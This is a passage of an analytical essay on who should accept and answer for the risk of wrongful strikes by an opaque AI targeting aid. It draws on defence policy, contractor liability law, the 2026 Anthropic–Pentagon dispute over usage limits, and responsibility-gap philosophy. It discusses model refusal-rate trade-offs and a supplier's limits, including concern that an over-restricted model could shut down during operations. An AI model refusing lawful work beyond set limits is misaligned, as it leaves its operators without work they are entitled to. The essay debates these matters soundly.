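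This only partly supports a more senior authority, because the policy sets no minimum rank. Its examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, posts that have more to do with equipment than with ordering strikes. After a strike on the wrong building, an investigator would know whom to ask about the aid's limits. It is less clear whether the Accountable Officer for an aid in daily use would be one of these officials or the commander of the headquarters, because the policy defines the role only as whoever is accountable for the capability "in its present state".

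Australia's defence AI policy requires the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs to be traceable. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* calls that standard "unachievable in practice" for electronic warfare systems that learn in the field. Read strictly, the requirement would also exclude the aid in the example, and no officer of any rank could accept its risk. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, supports the policy but notes that targeting doctrine still sets no standard for a soldier who has seconds to act on an AI recommendation from a coalition partner's tool. An Australian officer may be accountable for using American software that they have no power to test or change.

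### What states have promised each other

The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* asks states to ensure that senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI with high-consequence applications. These applications explicitly include uses other than weapons, so a decision aid that recommends buildings for air strikes should qualify, although the declaration does not define "high-consequence".

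The commitment is loose. The declaration is a set of guidelines with no legal force, as a Lieber Institute commentary explains. The February 2023 version, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, asked senior officials to oversee "all" such capabilities, but the final text dropped "all". Overseeing a programme also doesn't require approving it, so a government could keep the promise by briefing a general every quarter, even if the general never had to accept or refuse the risk.

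A later text on military AI drew less support. A February 2026 summit in A Coruña produced a document that encouraged clear chains of command, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Soon afterwards, RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, counted 40 states that backed it, compared with more than 60 for its 2024 predecessor. Britain and Australia endorsed it, but the United States did not.

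### Dividing the decision between levels

Wood and Rebera describe a way to split the decision between senior commanders and unit leaders. Senior commanders might decide whether to deploy an opaque system at all, based on a general understanding of what the system and the receiving units can do. Unit leaders would then decide who uses it and when, because they know which team members understand the system best and who is exhausted. In the example, a general might clear the aid for the campaign, and the head of the targeting cell might stop an analyst who arrived yesterday from using it.

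This division follows from Wood and Rebera's view that judgment is a limited resource. A theatre commander who made every decision about every tool would soon have no judgment left for anything else, so senior commanders delegate to people closer to the work. They also supervise those people, and should take the decision away from any subordinate who lacks the character or experience to handle an opaque system.

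Wood and Rebera would have commanders avoid opaque tools by default, and use them only when they expect to become too exhausted to exercise judgment otherwise, and only after considering transparent software or spare staff. Even this strict rule could allow routine use in a headquarters that has used software to shrink its targeting staff, because everyone there may be close to exhaustion every day. Senior commanders created that shortage, so they should have to show that the remaining staff can cope before they approve the tool.

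*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, specifies what the software may do at each level of command. Strategic staffs could use it to produce analyses and scenarios, but generals and the defence ministry would still make the decisions. In a theatre of operations, it could propose courses of action for the commander's approval. In tactical units, it could only give alerts and suggestions, and humans would directly control any action affecting a weapon.

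Neither scheme requires anyone to add up the errors. A general who clears an aid based on its test results needs to hear from the units how it performs on real buildings. Otherwise, even with the labour divided, nobody is still responsible for the total across the campaign.

### Distance, delay and routine

The senior authority should decide on the programme and its conditions in advance and leave individual strikes to commanders, because senior officials are too far away and too slow to review each one. If the enemy staff may leave the building in ten minutes, a minister has no time to study the file. The authority might instead forbid strikes on possible homes unless a source outside the aid confirms the target. Such a rule could have saved the apartment house without anyone calling the capital. It would also sometimes let a real command post escape, and whoever wrote the rule should be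 accountable for that too.

Software could also refer some strikes to a higher level of review automatically, as *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes for ambiguous or high-consequence cases. This would save time on easy cases, but it might well have missed the apartment house. A score of 0.9 doesn't look ambiguous, and the estimate of civilian harm was low because the staff had mistaken the residents for soldiers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related control for autonomous systems, in which software blocks an act outside a commander's limits or refers it to a named officer. This works better for enforcing limits on area, time and type of target, which a machine can check, than for catching a mistake about who lives in a building.

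Senior approval may also become routine. A general who gave two minutes to each of 340 nominations a day would need more than 11 hours, which is another reason not to send individual strikes upwards. Even with only a few programme approvals a year, senior leaders could end up signing files they don't understand. *Laying the Groundwork* calls for more AI training at senior levels and reports that every organisation's biggest problem is a shortage of qualified people. JSP 936 requires senior leaders to have advice from suitably qualified staff, but a shortage of such staff makes that difficult.

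The most senior leaders may also want the aid more than anyone else. In June 2026 Britain's defence secretary and senior leaders wrote to all defence personnel about the importance of adopting AI faster than adversaries, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). Two months earlier the ministry had opened a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of six and a half years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). The fast lane changes contracting and does not abolish the risk approvals, but it could leave less time to gather evidence for them. An official who has publicly demanded speed will also find it awkward to reject a system because it was rushed.

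Supporters can answer that elected legislatures exist partly to scrutinise such decisions. The Australian Department of Defence lists several bodies that oversee it, including parliamentary committees and the auditor-general. These bodies can question a minister about a whole programme, whereas a court martial would examine only one colonel's conduct. But they need figures to do so, and they cannot ask about wrong strikes that nobody has counted. Moving the decision to civilians may also weaken criminal accountability for it, because the Rome Statute makes civilian superiors harder to convict than military commanders.

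### Waivers

Exceptions can weaken a rule that sends risk decisions to a more senior authority. The US directive lets the deputy defence secretary waive senior review for urgent military need, and in a war almost every need can look urgent. JSP 936 has a softer provision, called tailoring, for AI that cannot meet some of its requirements. The team must assess and manage the additional risk, but if it rates that risk as moderate, the departure from the rules may not need approval from anyone outside the service.

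Abolishing waivers would be a mistake, because forces sometimes need a half-tested system to stop an attack that would kill their own people or civilians. A waiver from a named official is also a form of risk acceptance, and investigators can ask that official to defend it. A waiver would weaken the rule less if it lapsed after, say, 60 days, covered only one operation, and went to a legislative committee, in secret if necessary. An optimistic risk rating is harder to police than a waiver, because officially nobody has made an exception.

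### Mission command

Under mission command, a doctrine shared by the American, British and Australian forces, superiors set the aim and the limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve the aim. The doctrine exists because the person on the spot usually knows more and because communications fail. If a battalion needed a general's permission each time it used the AI aid, it would lose the initiative that the doctrine protects, and might be unable to use the aid at all once the enemy jammed its radios. The British Army, quoted in *Laying the Groundwork*, also warns that AI governance "should not be overly bureaucratic".

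Wood and Rebera reply that superiors have always given subordinates more or less latitude depending on what they can handle. Rules of engagement and casualty thresholds already limit what a colonel may approve, and few officers think these abolish mission command. Clearing an aid only for certain targets in a certain region sets the same kind of limit. The battalion could keep using the aid within those limits even when its radios are down.

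Requiring senior approval would still have drawbacks. A unit that had used the aid for months might know it was excellent at finding artillery in open country, yet have to wait for a distant office to clear it for that purpose. Senior approval could also make staff less cautious. They may feel they ought to trust an aid that a minister has cleared, and an analyst who doubted its recommendation about a building would then seem to be questioning the minister. The approval should therefore state how often the aid is wrong and that any unit may decline to use it.

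## The case for those who design, test and field the system

A general who clears the aid for a campaign has to rely on others for its error rate, usually the people who tested it. The testers and developers also made most of the choices that determine how often the aid is wrong and in which direction, including the training images, the threshold for a nomination, the analyst's screen and the conditions of use. Nobody at the headquarters could change those choices when the 0.9 appeared. This supports the case that the programme office, the testers and the certifying officials should accept the risk of wrong nominations and answer for them.

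Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, argues along these lines in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a soldier who sees one must judge from its movements and timing whether it is carrying explosives. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a human, developers can in principle build them into a model, and if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. This is his reply to the common view that only a human on the spot can read the cues. Either way, someone has to decide how many missed threats to accept in order to avoid attacking one innocent van. He thinks doctrine and rules of engagement should settle that beforehand, so that it doesn't vary between tired operators.

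His case against last-minute human overrides assumes that the operator has almost no time and no information that the system lacks. That assumption fits a van nearing a checkpoint better than a building that a drone could watch overnight. But the point about prior choices holds in both cases.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the aid scores 10,000 buildings in a city, of which 100 are command posts, and nominates every building above a threshold. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

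| Threshold | Command posts nominated | Command posts missed | Other buildings nominated | Share of nominations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 72 | 28 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.97 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 4% |

Better training could reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold only exchanges one for the other. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.97 removes six false nominations and loses 22 command posts. Suppose one false nomination in 20 is an apartment house with 40 residents, and the headquarters strikes everything on the list. On average, the higher threshold then saves this many residents:

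6 × 1/20 × 40 = 12

Meanwhile, 22 more command posts go on directing fire. If each would cause more than about 0.55 deaths (12 divided by 22) among friendly troops and civilians, the higher threshold causes more deaths than it prevents. The law of war does not weigh lives this simply, and a real staff would reject some nominations. But whoever sets the threshold makes a similar trade for every later user, perhaps without noticing, by picking a round number. The commander sees only the nominations and never learns about the 28 command posts the aid left off the list.

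The same software and threshold can also give very different results elsewhere. In a second city of the same size with only ten command posts, the aid would nominate about seven of them and still nominate about eight other buildings, so more than half its nominations would be false. An error rate therefore means little unless the testers say where they measured it.

How readily a language model refuses requests is a comparable setting. A model that seldom refuses will block fewer legitimate tasks, but also fewer mistaken or unlawful ones. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the Pentagon had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the document containing it was an early draft, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026).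 A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon says no current contract contains the wording. Even if the document was only a draft, officials had proposed a trade-off between the two kinds of error that the model's eventual users might never have heard about.

The threshold example also shows a weakness in the case for designers. Testers know better than anyone what each setting would do, but they have no special standing to decide how many residents a command post is worth. Santoro himself says the balance should reflect legal and political accountability, which suggests that senior commanders and ministers should decide. A sensible procedure would have the testers produce the table, a senior leader choose the row, and both sign it.

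### What the official would sign

An official who accepts a risk beforehand has to accept something definite. For the aid in the example, the statement might include these terms:

- Tested conditions: this version of the model, using daytime drone video of cities held by this enemy, where about one building in 100 is a command post.
- Known error rates: at a threshold of 0.9, one nomination in ten is false, and the aid misses 28 command posts in 100.
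- Prohibited uses: no strike on a possible home unless a source outside the aid confirms the target, and no nomination of individual people.
- Expiry: when developers retrain or replace the model, when anyone adds a new data feed, or after six months.

With such a statement, investigators could sort out much of what went wrong at the apartment house. If the headquarters had no outside source, the commander broke a stated limit and should answer for that. If the testers tried the aid only on easy buildings and so understated its errors, they should answer for that. If everyone did their job and this was the one nomination in ten expected to be wrong, the official who signed had accepted that risk and should have to explain why that error rate was good enough. Under the safety standard's software control categories, by contrast, a programme manager's signature may cover only unfinished testing.

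The programme manager should probably not sign for the risk alone, because that officer has a schedule to meet and pays for the tests. An independent test office could certify the error rates, and the programme manager would be responsible for the design.

The Pentagon already retests at least one supplier's models whenever a new version arrives, which suggests that the expiry term is practical even when developers retrain some models every few weeks. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit brought by Anthropic, describes how this works for the company's Claude models. A deployed Claude model cannot change on its own, so Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the new model before the military may use it in operations. They give it prompts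 that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with that of reference models and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the evaluation.

Even a model that never changes can go out of date if the enemy starts putting its command posts in schools, so the statement needs a time limit too. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* argues that the military must control when it upgrades and be able to return to an earlier version. Without those rights in the supplier's contract, an update could void the certificate in the middle of a campaign.

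### Why suppliers rarely pay

Companies do much of the design work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) cites contract records showing that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed in 2025 to build military prototypes for up to $200 million. A Cambridge researcher quoted in the article describes engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance and targeting. Yet a company whose model helped select an apartment house as a target would probably never pay damages for the strike.

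One reason is the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court established in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter's co-pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The court protected suppliers from such claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes the protection as narrow, since it applies only if the government directed the thing the claim is about.

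A second protection comes from the rule that people cannot sue the US government over the combat activities of its forces. Some courts had extended this rule to contractors in war zones, but the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that extension in *Hencely v. Fluor* in April 2026. A soldier had sued the contractor Fluor after one of its employees carried out a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*. The justices voted six to three to let the suit proceed because Fluor's alleged negligence went against military instructions. A contractor is now protected only for conduct that courts can fairly treat as the military's own. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, says courts now examine the specific conduct instead of applying a categorical rule.

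The residents' relatives would still find it hard to win. A US commander chose to strike, and a court is unlikely to see a clearer example of the military's own decision. The relatives would also have to prove that a fault in the model caused the deaths, using evidence that is probably secret. Their chances would be better if the company had delivered a different version from the one the Pentagon approved, or had hidden a failure it knew about.

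The 1988 test is hard to apply to opaque models. The Pentagon can specify a threshold or an error rate, but nobody can specify what a neural network will learn, so a court might find the specifications too vague to protect the supplier. Companies therefore have a reason to get an official to approve the threshold and to put it in the contract, which would also help investigators. But the duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a company may be better protected legally if it doesn't look for them. After the Fluor ruling, contractors were expected to reconsider how they handle risk and set prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

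### Whether a supplier may set limits

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a company may rule out risks that its military customer is willing to take. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to label the company a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

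Anthropic based its case on what a developer knows about its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company's limits on Claude's use came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, alter a deployed model or shut it down.

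The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the country fights, within the law, and that no vendor should have a veto. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By that account, the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who should rule them out. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander under fire who has to wait for a company's answer bears a risk that the company's terms created. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

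Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the risk that an over-restricted model could shut down during an operation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s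 Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

Opacity played a part in both cases. At the hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. Opacity is thus a reason to test every supplier's model rather than single one out.

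Apparently, neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the strike on the apartment house, because a person approved it. The dispute still matters in such cases because a certifying official needs developers to be frank about where their models fail. A company may not disclose those failures if it expects to lose its government business for doing so. Industry group CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the Washington ruling leaves contractors unsure what could get them excluded. The Pentagon could reply that it objected to binding terms, not warnings, and Hegseth did call Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February. Lin's finding of retaliation makes that reply less reassuring.

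Suppliers have a weaker case for prohibiting a use than for warning against it. A company knows its model's weaknesses, but it doesn't know about the battalion under fire and doesn't answer to voters. It seems reasonable to let suppliers state limits and refuse to sell, while a public official decides whether to exceed those limits and signs for the decision. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains that NSPM-11 favours the government more strongly, with contract clauses meant to stop companies from disabling or altering systems in use.

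The Pentagon was also able to replace the supplier. Michael said in September that about 90 percent of its classified work had moved off Claude, and Maven's had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Users' preferences and impressions of speed do not measure how often the new models are wrong, and a certificate based on tests of Claude would not have covered those models.

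### Unforeseen uses and many hands

The people who certify the aid will never have seen the particular building being targeted or the current phase of the war. Supporters answer that certifiers don't need to, because they certify the aid for a range of conditions and the commander judges whether a given strike falls within it. That works for a fuze, since engineers know that temperature and damp affect it. With an opaque model, nobody can be sure which conditions matter. If a power cut leads residents to put generators and aerials on their roofs, the aid may start to mistake homes for command posts, even though the city is still the one named in the certificate.

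Santoro would have operators, helped by software, watch for this kind of breakdown and intervene when the system as a whole seems to be failing. A sudden jump in nominations from one district might reveal the generator problem within days, though perhaps only after the first strikes.

Some headquarters will knowingly use the aid outside its limits. The commander should answer for that choice, as a pilot does for overloading an aircraft. But certifiers could exploit this rule by setting limits that are too strict. An official who prohibits using the aid wherever civilians might be present avoids nearly all the risk but makes the aid useless to a headquarters in a city. If the staff then ignore the limit every day, the commander again takes the blame for failures he or she had little control over. Certifiers should therefore have to review departures from the limits and, if half of a month's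 strikes fall outside them, explain why the limits still make sense.

Blame also becomes harder to place when many people contribute to a design. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Suppose labellers had mistakenly tagged some apartment houses as command posts, which raised this building's score from 0.86 to 0.9. An engineer had lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 because users complained that the lists were too short, and a designer had removed the sources from the screen to save space. With correct labels or the old threshold, the aid would not have nominated the building. With the sources on the screen, the analyst might have noticed that two of them repeated one rumour. Each of these people can truthfully say that their choice would have been harmless without the others.

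Santoro argues that everyone in the chain is accountable, but to different degrees. The armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and he would extend this to engineers, buyers and testers. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith would bear a different kind of responsibility from one who ignored a known fault. This works well when an engineer was negligent. But if the labellers, the engineer and the designer all acted in good faith, each bears only a small responsibility and nobody answers for the deaths.

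Requiring one official to sign for the whole system would help if that official were also accountable for its builders' choices. Unlike the commander, the official would have months to decide, access to the test results, and the power to refuse before anyone was under fire, but might have retired by the time of the strike.

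## The case that no individual can validly accept the risk

Some philosophers doubt that a colonel, a minister or a certifying official could settle who is responsible for the deaths in the apartment house by signing for the risk. They see a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. The argument was originally about machines that act by themselves, so only part of it applies to software that makes recommendations.

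### Learning machines and the operating manual

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts with ordinary objects such as candles. People blame the user if a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, but they blame the manufacturer if it explodes. The difference lies in the operating manual, which for a candle is just common knowledge. Control, and responsibility with it, passes from the manufacturer to the user because the manual specifies what the device will do.

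His argument about learning machines has four steps:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the maker or the user has that control, because the manual describes how the machine behaves.
3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour, and a neural network stores what it has learned in a form that nobody can read directly. No manual can say what it will do in a particular case.
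4. So neither the maker nor the user has enough control, and blaming either would be unjust.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but still be unable to predict this wait. Matthias also writes that even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, that does not answer the question of who is responsible for an error.

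The third step fits the lift better than the aid. The lift keeps learning after installation, whereas developers can freeze a targeting model before anyone uses it. Testers can then write a manual with its error rates and conditions of use. The commander could not use the manual to work out whether this particular 0.9 was wrong, but it is not clear that responsibility requires this. A doctor who prescribes a drug that seriously harms one patient in 10,000 can't predict which patient it will be, yet people still expect the doctor to justify the prescription. Matthias's argument works only if responsibility requires control over each outcome, not just over the risk, and he gives little support for that requirement.

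### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against a whole class of weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine has made no mistake about the facts. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom to try instead. He rules out each candidate:

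- The programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and in any case a machine that learns will make choices they could neither predict nor control.
- The commander is responsible as long as the weapon resembles artillery, which sometimes lands off target. But once the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it.
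- The machine cannot be responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow adds to this the moral premise that a war is just only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that an army owes its enemies at least this much, and that killing them with nobody to answer for it treats them "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical. An army could still blame the commanding officer, but that would be unfair to the officer.

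He makes an exception for accidents. An occasional death in war that is nobody's fault does not make the war unjust. A weapon fails his test only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties it causes. To reject the aid under this test, someone would have to show that most of its wrongful strikes are blameless, not just a single strike on an apartment house.

Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic and wanted morality and law to adapt, but Sparrow wanted the machines kept out of war.

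### What changes when a person approves

Sparrow wrote that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid his dilemma "in the short-to-medium term". He expected this to stop working because combat would become too fast for people and enemies would attack the communication links. He also thought a version of the problem would remain even with human approval. He gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible for firing on an aircraft that was wrongly marked. The commander who approved the strike on the building was in a similar position, though probably with more time.

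Approval gives back control over the act. Had the commander refused, the building would still be standing. What the commander lacked was knowledge, and people are often to blame for not knowing things. A driver who hits a child he didn't see is at fault if he never looked. So with a decision aid, whether there is a gap depends largely on whether somebody could have found out more:

| What happened before the strike | Whom people could fairly blame |
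|---|---|
| A drone could have watched the building overnight, and the commander chose not to wait | The commander |
| Nobody had measured the aid's error rate, and officials fielded it anyway | Those officials, and a commander who knew this and relied on the score |
| The analyst left out a report of children at the windows | The analyst |
| Labellers, engineers and designers each made a small, understandable slip | Nobody for the whole result |
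| Testing was sound, the need was urgent, and staff made every feasible check | Nobody |

Nobody is to blame in the last row, and perhaps nobody should be. The strike would resemble a justified artillery mission where one shell fell short. The officials and the commander would still have to explain why the risk was worth taking. The fourth row, the problem of many hands, is a better candidate for a real gap, because people could have done better.

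Matthias did not think human checking could close the gap. He discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he says nobody would need the machine if every machine could have its own expert. That goes too far, because checking is often easier than searching. An analyst who could never search 10,000 buildings may well be able to study the 80 that the aid nominates. Matthias's argument is stronger when the machine has information that its supervisor lacks. If the aid has combined a hundred intercepted calls that no one at headquarters has heard, the analyst is not really checking its work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* describes the gap for decision aids in similar terms, as a spread of agency between people and machines that obscures who is responsible.

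### Responsibility for taking the gamble

The most direct reply is that leaders are responsible for the risks they choose to take. A paper from the Dutch research institute HCSS (2025) accepts that there may be a gap in legal responsibility but denies that there is a moral one. It argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon causes if they deployed it when they knew, or should have known, that it might behave unpredictably and kill many people. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise thinks that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for deploying an "autonomous" weapon and for the consequences.

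This reply works because people can control a risk without controlling its outcome. A driver who shuts his eyes on a crowded street does not choose whom he hits, but that does not excuse him. Similarly, a commander who orders strikes on the targets the aid nominates chooses to expose people to its false nominations, even without choosing which ones are false.

People can also compare such risks before accepting them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* ran 90 simulated crises with three language models that are now long out of date. All three chose some civilian targets, but LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on them per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. An official who had picked LLaMA-3.1 could have known that it was the more dangerous choice, even though they could not have explained any single strike.

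*The Start Button Problem* (2025) offers a simpler version of the argument. Someone has to start the machine, and that person's decision is the last relevant human will behind the harm, which would not have happened without it. This shows that a human caused the deaths, but not that a human was at fault. It also picks out unlikely people, since the last human will in the example may have been that of the pilot, who knew less about the building than anyone.

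A commander who knows that the odds of an untested aid failing are unknown is more to blame for relying on it, because betting other people's lives on unknown odds is normally worse than betting them on known ones. A sceptic therefore cannot clear the commander of blame by answering that a gambler must at least know the odds. But the sceptic can still correctly object that signing for an unmeasured risk can make someone answerable for it without *entitling* them to accept it, just as a drunk driver is fully responsible for a journey he had no right to make.

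The residents' lack of consent is a weaker objection, because the law of war allows some attacks that endanger civilians living near a target, who never consent either. If consent were necessary, armies would have to give up artillery near towns as well as AI.

### Signing a blank cheque

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that when no one meets the conditions for blame, a person of high military or political standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if that promise is their only causal link to the weapons' actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility. In return for the prestige of an office, its holder would let unpredictable future events limit their freedom. Champagne and Tonkens admit that blaming an uninvolved person is usually scapegoating, but think informed consent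 makes the difference. They do not endorse the weapons themselves.

Consent can create some kinds of responsibility but not others. A minister can promise to explain every wrongful strike and to resign after the third, but no promise can make the minister guilty of someone else's carelessness. A blank cheque, in which the minister agrees in advance to answer for whatever happens, therefore provides accountability but leaves the gap in blame. The arrangement would be better if the minister saw tested error rates and set conditions of use before accepting the risk, because others could then criticise that decision. A minister who agrees to anything at all has mostly agreed to answer for bad luck.

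*A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023) examines a related proposal by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which they call a moral gambit. In this gambit, the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do things nobody predicted, hope that it won't, and accept responsibility if it does. They must accept that responsibility voluntarily, and it cannot simply come with a rank. Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because lethal ones put other people's lives at stake.

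The requirement that acceptance be voluntary is hard to meet in an army, because a colonel whose general has ordered the headquarters to use the aid has little choice. The ban on lethal gambits is also hard to confine to machines, since human analysts misidentify buildings in ways that nobody predicts. To apply the ban only to machines, Taddeo and Blanchard have to argue that machine errors are more unpredictable than human errors, or unpredictable in a different way. That may be true of a weapon that adapts in the field, but it is less clearly true of a frozen model with a long test record.

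Chomanski objects that armies would not enforce such a scheme. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody. He quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report that found that US military justice depends on commanders to decide whether a case goes to trial, even though an inquiry might cover their own conduct. Someone who has "accepted responsibility" in such a system has taken on very little risk of punishment.

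He then considers the opposite danger, that enforcement might work too well. He compares this to what happened at the US Food and Drug Administration in the early 1980s. Its reviewers were ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Regulators get blamed for harmful drugs they approve, but get little blame for deaths that occur while a useful drug awaits approval. An officer has the same reason to delay if they will be held responsible for the aid's errors but not for continued shelling directed by an undetected command post.

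Chomanski grants that the comparison is imperfect. Armies exist to use force and may tolerate more risk than drug regulators do. Commanders, unlike regulators, also suffer for inaction, since they can lose the battle. But both of his worries can apply to the same army. It might excuse colonels after a strike while its test officials are afraid to approve anything.

### Sharing responsibility through the system

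Other philosophers assign responsibility to more than one person. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) replies to Sparrow that the military hierarchy already divides responsibility between decision makers at different levels and limits what each may do. If autonomous weapons operate inside that hierarchy, their creators and their civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for the weapons' actions. In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Smith, of the US Naval Academy, proposes collective responsibility as a way to address both the responsibility gap and the problem of many hands.

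Schulzke's reply is convincing where each level had a definite job and did it badly. It is less convincing for the fourth row of the table, where the mistakes are small and honest. In principle, a collective could be held responsible for those mistakes, because the programme as a whole could have caught them. But blaming a collective has to carry a penalty for somebody. Champagne and Tonkens point out that fining a company works only because people inside it lose money. A defence ministry has no shareholders, and taxpayers would pay its fine.

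Nathan Wood returns to the individual user in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. He suggests treating people who work with opaque systems as "handlers", on the model of soldiers who work with dogs. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind either, but is supposed to know its training, its habits and the conditions in which it performs badly, and is responsible for letting it off the lead. The comparison describes well what a good analyst might learn about an aid, though Wood calls it only a starting point. An important difference is that a software update can abruptly change how the aid behaves, so an analyst who has spent six months learning its habits may have to start again.

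### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people had been using one name for several problems. They distinguish four gaps, which need different remedies. Applied to the apartment house, they look like this:

| Gap | In the example | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody is fairly to blame | Everyone was reasonably careful | None, or no-fault compensation |
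| Moral accountability: people cannot explain their conduct to those it affects | The commander can tell the relatives only that the score was 0.9 | Evidence outside the aid, which the commander can describe |
| Public accountability: officials cannot explain themselves to a public body | A minister cannot tell a committee how often the aid is wrong | Records, test results and counts of wrongful strikes |
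| Active responsibility: people do not know or feel what they ought to prevent | The engineer who lowers the threshold never thinks about residents | Training, and a named duty for each job |

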